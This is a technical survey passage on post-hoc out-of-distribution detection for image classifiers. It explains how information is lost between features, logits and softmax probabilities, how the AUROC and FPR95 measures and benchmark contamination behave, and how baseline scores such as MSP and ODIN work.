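# Out-of-distribution scores from a classifier's features, logits and softmax probabilities

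## The classifier, the detection task and how scores are judged

An image classifier assigns every input to one class from a fixed list, even when the input belongs to none of them. A network trained on cats and dogs will label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog, sometimes with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of catching such inputs, so that a system can abstain or ask a person. Post-hoc methods do this without retraining the classifier. They compute one score per input from numbers the classifier already produces when it makes a prediction. These numbers can be features, logits or softmax probabilities, which the classifier computes in that order.

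### From image to probabilities

Consider a photograph of a beagle and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, trained on ImageNet-1k (about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes). The encoder, which is by far the largest part of the network, turns the 224-by-224-pixel picture into a grid of values and averages over the positions of the grid. The result is the feature vector $h$, here 2,048 numbers. A single linear layer then computes one number per class, the logits:

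$$l = Wh + b$$

$W$ has a row for each class and a column for each feature, and $b$ has a constant for each class. The beagle logit is the inner product of $h$ with the beagle row of $W$, plus the beagle constant. It grows when $h$ turns toward that row and, if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, when $h$ gets longer.

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each one and divides by the sum:

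$$p_c = \frac{e^{l_c}}{\sum_k e^{l_k}}$$

With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and the probabilities are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, which is always the class with the largest logit.

Training adjusts the encoder, $W$ and $b$ together to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For an image whose true class is $y$, the loss is

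$$-\log p_y = \log \sum_k e^{l_k} - l_y$$

In the three-class example, the loss is 0.07 if the first class is correct and 3.07 if the second is. Every training image belongs to one of the known classes, so training teaches the classifier to tell those classes apart. The loss has no term for images from outside them, so any use $h$, $l$ or $p$ have for OOD detection is a by-product of learning to classify.

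The sizes of these vectors vary a lot between networks. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) lists them for several standard models, including ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16, which recur throughout the OOD literature. ResNet-18 is a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and researchers usually train it on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, collections of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes. ViT-B/16 is a transformer that cuts the image into patches. Its feature vector comes from an extra "class" position that the network processes alongside the patches.

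| Network | Training data | Features in $h$ | Classes | Weights in $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 512 | 10 | 5,120 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 512 | 100 | 51,200 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 2,048 | 1,000 | 2,048,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | 768 | 1,000 | 768,000 |

ResNet-50 has about twice as many features as classes and ViT-B/16 has fewer, which affects how much the linear layer can lose.

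### Scores, thresholds and two measures

A detector is a scoring function plus a threshold. Here, a higher score means that an input is more in-distribution (ID), or more like the training data. Some papers use the opposite convention, and changing the sign converts their scores. To set the threshold, one scores held-out ID images and picks the value that keeps a chosen share of them, usually 95%. The detector rejects any input that scores lower. Setting the threshold requires no OOD examples, which is useful because nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs will appear.

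Many scores have other settings, though, and tuning these can involve OOD examples. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced a separate OOD validation set for this tuning in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detection methods, because several earlier papers had tuned on the test images. The validation set shares no classes with the test sets.

Most papers report two measures of how well a score separates ID images from OOD images. Suppose twenty ID images score 11, 12, 13 and so on up to 30, and five OOD images score 5.5, 8.5, 11.5, 14.5 and 20.5.

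AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. Here, the ID image scores higher in 85 of the 100 possible pairs (20 + 20 + 19 + 16 + 10), so the AUROC is 85%. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. The calculation doesn't use a threshold.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the ID images. A lower FPR95 is better. A threshold of 12 accepts 19 of the 20 ID images. It also accepts the OOD images that score 14.5 and 20.5, so FPR95 is 40%.

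AUROC and FPR95 can respond very differently to the same change in scores. If the two weakest ID images scored 1 and 2 instead of 11 and 12, AUROC would fall to 80%, but the threshold would have to drop to 2, so all five OOD images would pass and FPR95 would rise to 100%. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring few percent of ID images, while AUROC averages over all of them. The two measures can differ in a similar way on real data. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 detectors on a strong classifier. The best AUROCs on two hard test sets were nearly equal, at 84.2% and 83.3%, but the best FPR95 values on the same sets were 65.0% and 48.2%.

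FPR95 values from different papers may also not be comparable, because papers differ in which class they treat as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. In the first example above, this gives 50% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same under both conventions, so it is safer to compare across papers. Sampling noise also matters, at least for small test sets. Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate that the standard error of FPR95 for a fixed threshold is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ with $n$ OOD images, or just under 2 percentage points for 655 images.

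### What counts as out-of-distribution

Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and supplied one. Their definition uses the space of all pairs of an input and its label. A distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if, for every share $\delta$ below 1 and every positive $\epsilon$, some region of that space holds more than $\delta$ of the new distribution's probability and less than $\epsilon$ of the training distribution's. Loosely, nearly all of the new distribution's probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. Pictures of cars are OOD for an animal classifier in this sense.

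*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division between semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class the classifier never learned, and covariate shift, where the image looks different but the label still applies (added noise, say, or a cartoon instead of a photograph). Standard benchmarks test only for new classes, so heavily blurred dogs remain ID, although they seem to meet the literal definition of OOD if the training data contained none. Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" version that adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the training classes to the ID side. A good detector should accept these images, but every current method had serious trouble with the task.

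The ResNet-18 networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 classify about 77% of test images correctly. The other 23% still count as ID, so a detector that rejects them scores lower, even though a user might want them rejected. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) notes that OOD detection and misclassification detection developed as separate research fields, although both aim to stop classifiers from failing silently.

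The two goals can conflict. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 normally and another with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into one another. The CutMix network was better at separating handwritten digits from CIFAR images, but its confidence was less useful for detecting its own errors. They propose using one score and threshold to decide whether an input is ID, then a second score and threshold to decide whether to trust the label.

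OOD inputs range from close relatives of the training classes (near-OOD) to plainly different inputs (far-OOD). The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), separated the two by type of shift. Near-OOD sets differ from the ID data only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also look obviously different. The revised benchmark follows this rule for CIFAR-10, with other small photographs of objects in the near group and digits, textures and scenes in the far group. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that no such division is obvious, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its test sets by how well detectors did on them.

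Near-OOD detection is therefore harder on ImageNet by construction. On CIFAR, whether it is harder has to be measured, and sometimes it isn't. For example, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and the largest softmax probability as the score, the average AUROC was 80.3% on the near group and 77.8% on the far group.

### The test sets and their errors

Six OOD test sets recur in evaluations of ImageNet classifiers. The table below lists their contents, but for three of them, how the images were selected matters as much as what they show.

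Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-O from images that fall outside the 1,000 classes but that a ResNet-50 still gave a high softmax probability. This selection biases the set against scores that rely on that probability, even when they come from other networks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, used the largest softmax probability from BiT, a different ResNet variant, as the score and got an AUROC of 57.1% on ImageNet-O, compared with 84.2% on OpenImage-O.

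Wang and colleagues built OpenImage-O themselves. At least two people compared each candidate photograph with the ten ImageNet classes that a classifier ranked most likely, and the photograph was included only if they agreed that it belonged to none of them. SSB-Hard comes from *Open-Set Recognition* (2021). Vaze, Han and colleagues chose its classes from the larger ImageNet-21K collection because they are close in meaning to the training classes.

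Several of these sets contain images that are not OOD. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of the older sets and counted those that show an object from a training class. The fourth column gives their results. The last column gives the lowest FPR95 that Rozumnyi and colleagues obtained with any of their 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large transformer.

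| Test set | Images | Content | Showing a training class | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 10,000 | Plants from 110 species | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Textures | 5,640 | Surfaces and patterns of 47 kinds | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | Varied photographs, selected one by one | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | Images that drew confident wrong predictions | 20.2% | 18.0% |
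| NINCO | 5,879 | 64 classes, many of them species | None by design | 16.9% |
| SSB-Hard | 49,000 | 980 classes close in meaning to the training classes | 41.6% | 33.1% |

Some of the contamination comes from classes that overlap with ImageNet's. For example, SSB-Hard has a class "rainbow lorikeet", and "lorikeet" is an ImageNet class. The rest comes from ImageNet objects that happen to appear in images of other classes, like the zebras among the "striped" images in Textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues made NINCO as a replacement and checked every image themselves.

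These errors bias comparisons against better classifiers and scores. In one of their examples, a vision transformer correctly recognises a pole beside a desert road and accepts the image, which the benchmark records as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 misses the pole and has low confidence, so the benchmark counts its rejection as correct. Contaminated test sets also hid part of the advantage of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature lies from the training features. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from a set of species photographs, FPR95 fell by 33.2 points for this distance and by 25.6 points for the largest softmax probability.

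If about 42% of the images in SSB-Hard show a training class, an ideal detector would accept nearly all of those and have an FPR95 of around 40%. The reported 33.1% is lower, which implies that the detector is rejecting a fair number of images it should accept, and the benchmark counts those rejections as successes.

Pretraining can also make results look better than they should. Many modern classifiers, including EVA02-L and the usual ViT-B/16, learn from ImageNet-21K before the final training on 1,000 classes. ImageNet-O and SSB-Hard come from that collection or a close variant, so the classifier may have already seen their supposedly unseen classes during pretraining. *ICONIC-444* (2026) raises this objection against ImageNet-OOD, a newer and cleaner set with the same origin.

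The ID data has errors too. An earlier relabelling had left 2,597 ImageNet validation images without a class, and Rozumnyi and colleagues identified 655 of them that show something outside the 1,000 classes. These images had counted as ID data for years, and they are very hard to detect as OOD. Across eight classifiers and 21 detectors, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%.

### Sorting scores by their source

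Sorting scores by the stage they come from goes back to Wang and colleagues, who did it to motivate ViM, their new score that combines features with logits. They divided existing scores into those computed from probabilities, such as the largest softmax probability, those computed from logits, such as the largest logit, and those computed from features, such as the Mahalanobis distance. Their results table lists the source of the Mahalanobis distance as "feat+label", because computing it requires the training labels as well as the features.

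Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MOODv2*, adopted the three headings almost word for word and averaged their results under each. Rozumnyi and colleagues, in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, group probability scores with logit scores and add a group for methods that alter the features or the last layer's weights before computing logits. Papers therefore classify borderline methods differently. ReAct, which clips large feature values and then computes a score from the resulting logits, is "feat+logit" in Wang and colleagues' main table, a feature method in *MOODv2*, and part of the extra group in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. Merging probability and logit scores makes the grouping simpler but hides a difference between them, since softmax removes information that the logits still hold.

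## What is lost between features, logits and probabilities

A step loses information when it maps two different inputs to the same output. No score computed from the output alone can then tell those inputs apart. The linear layer and softmax are simple enough that we can work out exactly which differences each one removes.

### The linear layer

Suppose two images have features $h$ and $h + n$. Their logits are $Wh + b$ and $Wh + Wn + b$, so the logits are identical exactly when $Wn = 0$. The vectors $n$ that satisfy this equation form the null space of $W$. Its dimension is

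$$d - \operatorname{rank}(W) \ge d - C$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ the number of classes, because the rank of $W$ can't exceed its number of rows. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the null space has at least 2,048 − 1,000 = 1,048 dimensions, more than half of the feature space. For ResNet-18, the null space takes up at least 412 of the 512 dimensions on CIFAR-100 and 502 on CIFAR-10.

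*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che et al., 2024) applies this to the energy score, the log-sum-exp of the logits. If the features of an ID image and an OOD image differ by a null-space vector, the two images have the same energy. The same is true of every other score that uses only logits or probabilities.

Such images can be constructed. In *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, Cook, Zare and Gader (2020) pointed out that no layer of a network can distinguish inputs that differ only by a component in its null space. According to Wang and colleagues, Cook, Zare and Gader altered images heavily while keeping the change in the features inside the null space. The results looked like none of the training images, but the classifier stayed confident.

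The discarded component can also be useful for detection. In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) used cosine similarity to compare the null-space component of each test feature with those of training images on a ResNet-50. This gave an AUROC of 92.2% on far-OOD sets and 66.4% on near-OOD sets. Energy, which depends only on what the linear layer keeps, got 89.5% and 75.9%. On this network, the null space therefore held a lot of information about images very different from the training classes and less about images similar to them.

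Some papers use "discarded" more loosely. Yang and colleagues split each feature into a component along the predicted class's row of $W$ and a residual, and say the classifier discards the residual. For ResNet-50, the residual has 2,047 dimensions. If $W$ has full rank, 999 of them lie outside its null space and still affect the logits of other classes.

### Softmax

Softmax removes much less. As in the cross-entropy loss, the log of a probability is

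$$\log p_c = l_c - \log \sum_k e^{l_k}$$

Softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same sum, which cancels when we subtract one class's log-probability from another's: $\log p_c - \log p_j = l_c - l_j$. The probabilities therefore preserve every difference between logits. Two logit vectors give the same probabilities only if they differ by a common offset, a constant added to every logit. Softmax loses this offset but preserves the other $C - 1$ degrees of freedom in the logits.

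Wang and colleagues write that "the softmax further discards the norm of logits", which is only partly right. With $\bar l$ for the mean logit, the squared norm is

$$\|l\|^2 = \sum_c (l_c - \bar l)^2 + C\,\bar l^{\,2}$$

Softmax preserves the differences between logits but loses any constant added to all of them. For example, doubling the logits 5, 2 and 1 doubles their norm and raises the largest probability from 0.936 to 0.997. Adding 10 to each of the original logits roughly quadruples the norm but changes no probability.

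This assumes exact arithmetic. In single precision, a computer rounds the largest probability to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds the next largest by more than about 17, so log-probabilities are safer to use.

For the predicted class, the equation above becomes an identity that links three common scores:

$$\log \max_c p_c = \max_c l_c - \log \sum_k e^{l_k}$$

The log of the largest probability is the largest logit minus the log-sum-exp of the logits. Adding a constant to every logit raises the largest logit and the log-sum-exp equally, so the largest probability doesn't change. If a class other than the predicted one gets a slightly higher logit, the log-sum-exp rises, the largest probability falls and the largest logit stays the same.

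The best score for OOD detection can depend on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compares the largest softmax probability, the largest logit and energy on three networks. The largest probability had the lowest FPR95 on ResNet-50d, energy on MobileNetV3, and the largest logit on a Swin Transformer.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) used the identity to argue for energy over the largest probability. In its example, a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had a largest probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, while the log-sum-exp was 11.19 for the first and 7.11 for the second.

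The example shows that energy can separate images that the largest probability barely separates, but not that softmax removed the relevant information. The largest probability is only one of ten, and it is close to 1 for every confident prediction. The gap of 4.08 could come from the common offset, but it could also come from larger differences between the logits, which the full set of probabilities preserves.

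To test whether a score uses anything that softmax removes, one can add a constant to every logit and see whether the score changes. If it never does, the score is a function of the probabilities, even if its formula is written in logits. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes a score equal to the largest logit minus the average of the others. This score is 3.5 for logits of 5, 2 and 1, and still 3.5 for 15, 12 and 11, because the added constant cancels. It can therefore be computed from the probabilities alone. The largest logit, energy and the norm of the logits do change when a constant is added.

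### A worked example

An example classifier has three features and two classes. The rows of $W$ are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and there is no bias, so the logits are the first two features and the null space of $W$ is the third coordinate axis. Training features cluster around (6, 1, 0) for one class and (1, 6, 0) for the other, with covariance 0.25 times the identity. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean is therefore the squared Euclidean distance divided by 0.25.

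Input P lies at a class mean. Q differs from P only in the null space, and R differs from P only in that each of its logits is 4 lower. S is halfway between the two class means.

| Input | Feature | Largest probability | Log-sum-exp | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Size of third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (6, 1, 0) | 0.993 | 6.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | (6, 1, 4) | 0.993 | 6.01 | 64 | 4 |
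| R | (2, −3, 0) | 0.993 | 2.01 | 128 | 0 |
| S | (3.5, 3.5, 0) | 0.5 | 4.19 | 50 | 0 |

High values in the last two columns indicate OOD inputs. The largest probability separates only S from P. The log-sum-exp separates R and S from P, but not Q. The third coordinate separates only Q from P. The Mahalanobis distance separates all three from P.

The distance works so well here because training features vary equally little in every direction. If their variance along the third coordinate were 16, Q's squared distance would be 1 and Q would look like an ordinary training example. A difference in the null space is evidence of an OOD input only if training features rarely differ in that way.

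### When there are more classes than features

ViT-B/16 has 768 features and 1,000 classes, so $d - C$ is negative and the bound doesn't guarantee that the null space contains a nonzero vector. Unless the columns of $W$ are linearly dependent, the null space contains only the zero vector, and $h = W^{+}(l - b)$ recovers the feature vector exactly from the logits, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$.

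Softmax generally loses no information about the feature either. Two features give the same probabilities only if $W$ maps their difference to a vector whose entries are all equal. The columns of $W$ are 768 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, and usually no combination of them gives such a vector other than zero.

The linear layer can still shrink feature changes in some directions. The singular value decomposition of $W$ gives a set of perpendicular feature directions, each with a singular value $\sigma$. Moving a feature a distance $t$ in one of these directions changes the logits by a vector of length $t\sigma$. Isaac-Medina and colleagues show that, for displacements perpendicular to the null space, the smallest change is $t$ times the smallest non-zero singular value. The log-sum-exp changes by no more than the logits do, so when $\sigma$ is small, an image can be far from the training features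 and still have almost the same energy as a training image.

They tried to reduce both problems by adding a narrower linear layer before the classifier and penalising small singular values during training. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, their methods reduced the FPR95 of an existing energy-based detector from about 40% to 36%. These changes also affect what the network learns, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from reducing the effects of null spaces or small singular values.

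Information in directions that $W$ shrinks but does not remove can be recovered, at least in exact arithmetic. The Mahalanobis distance recovers it by dividing the displacement in each direction by the spread of the training data in that direction. If $W$ has no null space, the distance is the same whether it is computed from features or from logits, using the pseudoinverse of the logit covariance. If a feature score beats a logit score on ViT-B/16, it is therefore probably because the formulas differ, not because the logits lack information.

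### Why the mean logit may hardly vary

With a common way of training ResNets, the common offset mostly disappears at the linear layer, before softmax can remove it. The reason is a property of the cross-entropy gradient. For one training image, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_c - y_c$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The gradient for $w_c$, the row of $W$ for that class, is $(p_c - y_c)h$. Summing over classes gives

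$$\sum_c (p_c - y_c)\,h = (1 - 1)\,h = 0$$

The changes to the rows always cancel, so a step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) leaves their mean, $\bar w$, where it was. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a factor of $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay strength. With constant settings, after $T$ steps,

$$\bar w_T = (1 - \eta\lambda)^T\,\bar w_0 \approx e^{-\eta\lambda T}\,\bar w_0$$

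The mean logit of an image is $\bar l = \bar w \cdot h + \bar b$, where $\bar b$ is the mean bias. As $\bar w$ approaches zero, the mean logit approaches $\bar b$, which is the same for every image, so it can't help separate them.

In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derived this exponential decay from the fact that a common offset doesn't affect the loss. They trained VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images with several strengths of weight decay. The column sums of the last layer, which are $C$ times the entries of $\bar w$, matched the predicted curves almost perfectly.

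How much $\bar w$ shrinks depends on the training settings. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 and 40,000 steps, $\eta\lambda T$ is 2, so without momentum $\bar w$ shrinks to about 14% of its initial length. The usual momentum setting of 0.9 multiplies the effect of each step by roughly ten, which shrinks $\bar w$ to about two billionths of its initial length. The initial length is also small, because the rows start as random vectors that largely cancel when averaged. With 1,000 classes, their mean is typically about 1/32 as long as a single row.

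If the mean logit is effectively constant, energy contains nothing that the probabilities lack. Averaging the equation for $\log p_c$ over all classes and rearranging gives

$$\log \sum_k e^{l_k} = \bar l - \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \log p_c$$

With $\bar l$ fixed, the right-hand side depends only on the probabilities, and so does the largest logit, by the identity above. Energy can still do better than the largest probability on such a network, but only because it summarises the same probabilities differently.

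In the worked example, subtracting the mean row, (0.5, 0.5, 0), from both rows gives new weights of (0.5, −0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0). The null space now has two dimensions, because it also includes the direction (1, 1, 0). The last column below gives each input's distance from the nearest class mean within the null space.

| Input | Logits | Largest probability | Log-sum-exp | Null-space distance |
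|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2.5, −2.5) | 0.993 | 2.51 | 0 |
| Q | (2.5, −2.5) | 0.993 | 2.51 | 4 |
| R | (2.5, −2.5) | 0.993 | 2.51 | 5.66 |
| S | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |

P and R now have equal logits, so energy no longer separates them. The probabilities are unchanged, and so are the classifier's predictions and loss. More generally, adding any vector $u$ to every row of $W$ adds $u \cdot h$ to the log-sum-exp without changing any probability. Cross-entropy doesn't depend on this offset, so it does not train the offset to be useful for OOD detection. Anything the offset contributes comes from the initial weights, the optimiser and weight decay.

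The argument requires a softmax cross-entropy loss with targets that sum to one, which includes smoothed labels, and nothing else in the loss may depend on the common offset. Weight decay must apply equally to all rows of the last layer and run for long enough. The argument also depends on the optimiser. Kar (2026) proves in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* that only weight decay changes the mean row under SGD, with or without momentum, and under some newer optimisers such as Muon.

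Adam, which is common for transformers, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size, so the updates no longer sum to zero. In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) identified this as the cause of a collective drift in the word vectors of language models. Kar trained a small 512-class softmax classifier for 300 steps with each of twelve optimisers. The mean row moved by 0.66 under Adam and only by rounding error under SGD. However, a quarter of the classes never occurred in the training data, and rare classes drive the drift, so the effect may be smaller for image classifiers with balanced classes.

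In a trained ResNet-50, Zöngür and colleagues computed the feature direction $W^{+}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. They call it the softmax-invariant direction because moving along it raises every logit equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. It aligned almost perfectly with the direction that has the smallest non-zero singular value of $W$. They suggest that $W$ becomes insensitive to this direction during training because moving along it does not change the loss.

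Multiplying $W^\top$ by the unit vector $\mathbf{1}/\sqrt{C}$ gives a vector of length $\sqrt{C}\,\|\bar w\|$. By the gradient argument, weight decay pushes this length toward zero, which produces a very small singular value. If $\bar w$ reached zero exactly, $\mathbf{1}$ would be in the null space of $W^\top$. ResNet-50 would then lose at least 1,049 dimensions at the linear layer, and softmax would remove no more.

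The features vary a lot along this direction. Zöngür and colleagues compared it with the principal directions of the training features and found that it overlapped with many of the high-variance ones, most of all with the one with the highest variance. The variation of the mean logit is thus a large feature variation multiplied by a very small weight. This variation is easy to measure on any network by comparing how much $\bar l$ and the log-sum-exp vary across images.

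### The best possible score at each stage

$W$ and $b$ are fixed after training, so any function of the logits is also a function of the features. Similarly, any function of the probabilities is also a function of the logits. For any given ID and OOD distributions, the best feature score is therefore at least as good as the best logit score, which is at least as good as the best probability score. Scores that combine stages count as feature scores, because logits and probabilities can both be computed from $h$.

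In theory, the best score is the likelihood ratio, which is the input's probability density under the ID distribution divided by its density under the OOD distribution. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score detects more OOD inputs at any given false alarm rate. The likelihood ratio therefore has the highest possible AUROC.

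The logits can lose all the information that a feature score uses to detect OOD inputs. Suppose the OOD inputs in the worked example match the training features in the first two coordinates but have a third coordinate near 4, like Q. The likelihood ratio of the features then separates OOD inputs from training inputs almost perfectly, while every logit score has an AUROC of 50%. But if the likelihood ratio depends on the features only through the logits, the best logit score is as good as the best feature score.

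This reasoning does not rank the scores that people use. It also applies to the encoder, so the best score computed from raw pixels is at least as good as the best feature score, but that doesn't make pixels a good basis for a practical detector. The likelihood ratio requires the OOD distribution, which is unknown. Zhang and Wischik (2022) show in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the ID density alone is not a safe substitute. In their example, training data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD data come from a much narrower one with the same mean, so the OOD points lie where the ID density is highest. If the narrower distribution has a standard deviation of 0.1, using the ID density as the score gives an AUROC of only about 6%.

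They also point out that practical scores can be interpreted as likelihood ratios with an assumed OOD distribution. For example, using the entropy of the softmax probabilities amounts to assuming that OOD inputs are distributed like ID inputs but with more weight on those with uncertain predictions. This assumption fits S, which lies between the classes, but not Q or R. A score from a later stage can therefore detect OOD inputs better if its assumed distribution is closer to the actual one.

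Extra information can also make a score worse if most of it is irrelevant. Li and colleagues argue that only a few feature dimensions are useful for OOD detection, and that a model typically can't identify them without OOD data. Suppose the worked example had 2,045 more features that vary independently around zero with variance 0.25, for ID and OOD inputs alike, and have zero weight in $W$. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an ID input from its class mean would then average 2,048, with a standard deviation of 64. For OOD inputs at S it would average 2,095, so the AUROC would be only about 70%, even with the means and covariance known exactly. The largest probability doesn't depend on the added features, so it would still separate S from the ID inputs almost perfectly.

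## Scores from softmax probabilities

Scores computed from softmax probabilities can use only the differences between logits, because softmax removes the logits' common offset and the linear layer has already removed the features' null-space component. They are the oldest scores in the field, and the simplest of them is still the standard baseline.

### The largest probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the probability of the predicted class as the score:

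$$s_{\text{MSP}} = \max_c p_c$$

Most papers call it the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. It takes one forward pass and has no settings apart from the threshold.

MSP works because minimizing the cross-entropy loss pushes $p_y$ toward 1 on ID training images, which widens the gap between the true class's logit and the others. This gap mostly carries over to new images of the same classes. Training doesn't widen the gap for OOD images, which often match several classes weakly instead of one strongly, so their logits tend to be closer together. However, an OOD image that contains the patterns of one class can still get a probability near 1.

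Hendrycks and Gimpel stressed that the probability is a poor measure of confidence in absolute terms. Their classifier for the handwritten digits of MNIST gave random noise an average probability of 91%. The AUROC was still 90%, because most digits scored even higher. Against photographs of scenes, MSP had an AUROC of 95% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 91% for one trained on CIFAR-100. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper articles, the AUROC was 80% for words from tweets but only 61% for words from weblogs, whose style is closer to newspapers.

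*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this work with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes MSP as a baseline that was still not trivial to beat.

### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, added two changes to MSP and called the result ODIN. It has three steps:

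1. Run the image $x$ through the network, divide every logit by a temperature $T$ and apply softmax. Let $S(x;T)$ be the largest probability.
2. Compute the gradient of $\log S$ with respect to the pixels, and shift each pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises $S$:
$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$
3. Run $\tilde x$ through the network and use $S(\tilde x;T)$ as the score.

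The second step perturbs the image as an adversarial attack would, but in the direction that makes the network more confident in its prediction. To a first approximation, this raises $\log S$ by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute pixel gradients. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for ID images, even among images that start with the same score, so the step widens the gap between ID and OOD scores.

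On a DenseNet (a convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, with small crops from ImageNet photographs as OOD images, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. Most of the reduction came from the temperature. When Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on crops of scene photographs, the best settings were $T = 1{,}000$ and no pixel shift. These settings gave an FPR95 of 6.6% on the ImageNet crops. The shift mattered more for whole ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, where FPR95 was 40.7% with MSP, 14.9% with the temperature alone and 7.5% with both changes. Neither change helped much on near-OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, AUROC rose from 89.0% to 89.8%.

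The far-OOD results somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Liang and colleagues used 1,000 held-out images from each OOD test set to choose among ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$. However, they showed that settings tuned on one set usually worked well on others. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the search for $\varepsilon$ so that it needs no OOD images.

### The large-temperature limit

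It may seem odd that a temperature of 1,000 helps, since it makes every probability almost equal to $1/C$. But a detector only needs the order of the scores, and the temperature changes the order. Without the pixel shift,

$$S(x;T) = \frac{1}{\sum_k e^{-(l_{\max} - l_k)/T}}$$

When $T$ is much larger than the gaps between logits, we can replace each $e^{-u}$ by $1 - u$. With $\bar l$ for the mean logit, this gives

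$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{C - \frac{1}{T}\sum_k (l_{\max} - l_k)} \approx \frac{1}{C}\left(1 + \frac{l_{\max} - \bar l}{T}\right)$$

$C$ and $T$ are the same for every image, so the score ranks images by $l_{\max} - \bar l$, the largest logit minus the mean logit. For logit gaps of about 10 and $T = 1{,}000$, the next term of the expansion is about 0.5% as large. Liang and colleagues derived an equivalent limit and found that raising $T$ beyond about 100 made little difference.

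Suppose a photograph of a dog has logits of 6, 5 and −5 for dog, cat and truck, and an OOD image has logits of 4, 1 and 1. At $T = 1$ the largest probabilities are 0.73 and 0.91, so MSP ranks the OOD image higher. At $T = 1{,}000$ they are 0.3347 and 0.3340, so the dog ranks higher. The ordinary softmax depends mostly on the gap between dog and its closest competitor, cat, while a high temperature gives equal weight to the large gap between dog and truck. Liang and colleagues saw this pattern in one of their examples. For a CIFAR-10 dog, the cat logit was close to the dog logit but the vehicle logits were far below, whereas an OOD image had one large logit and the others were close together.

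*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* scores an image by its largest logit minus the average of the others. This equals $C/(C-1)$ times $l_{\max} - \bar l$, so it ranks images exactly as ODIN without the pixel shift does in this limit.

If the mean logit is the same for every image, $l_{\max} - \bar l$ also ranks images in the same order as the largest logit alone. SGD with enough weight decay pushes a network toward a constant mean logit, by the gradient argument given earlier.

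### Entropy and GEN

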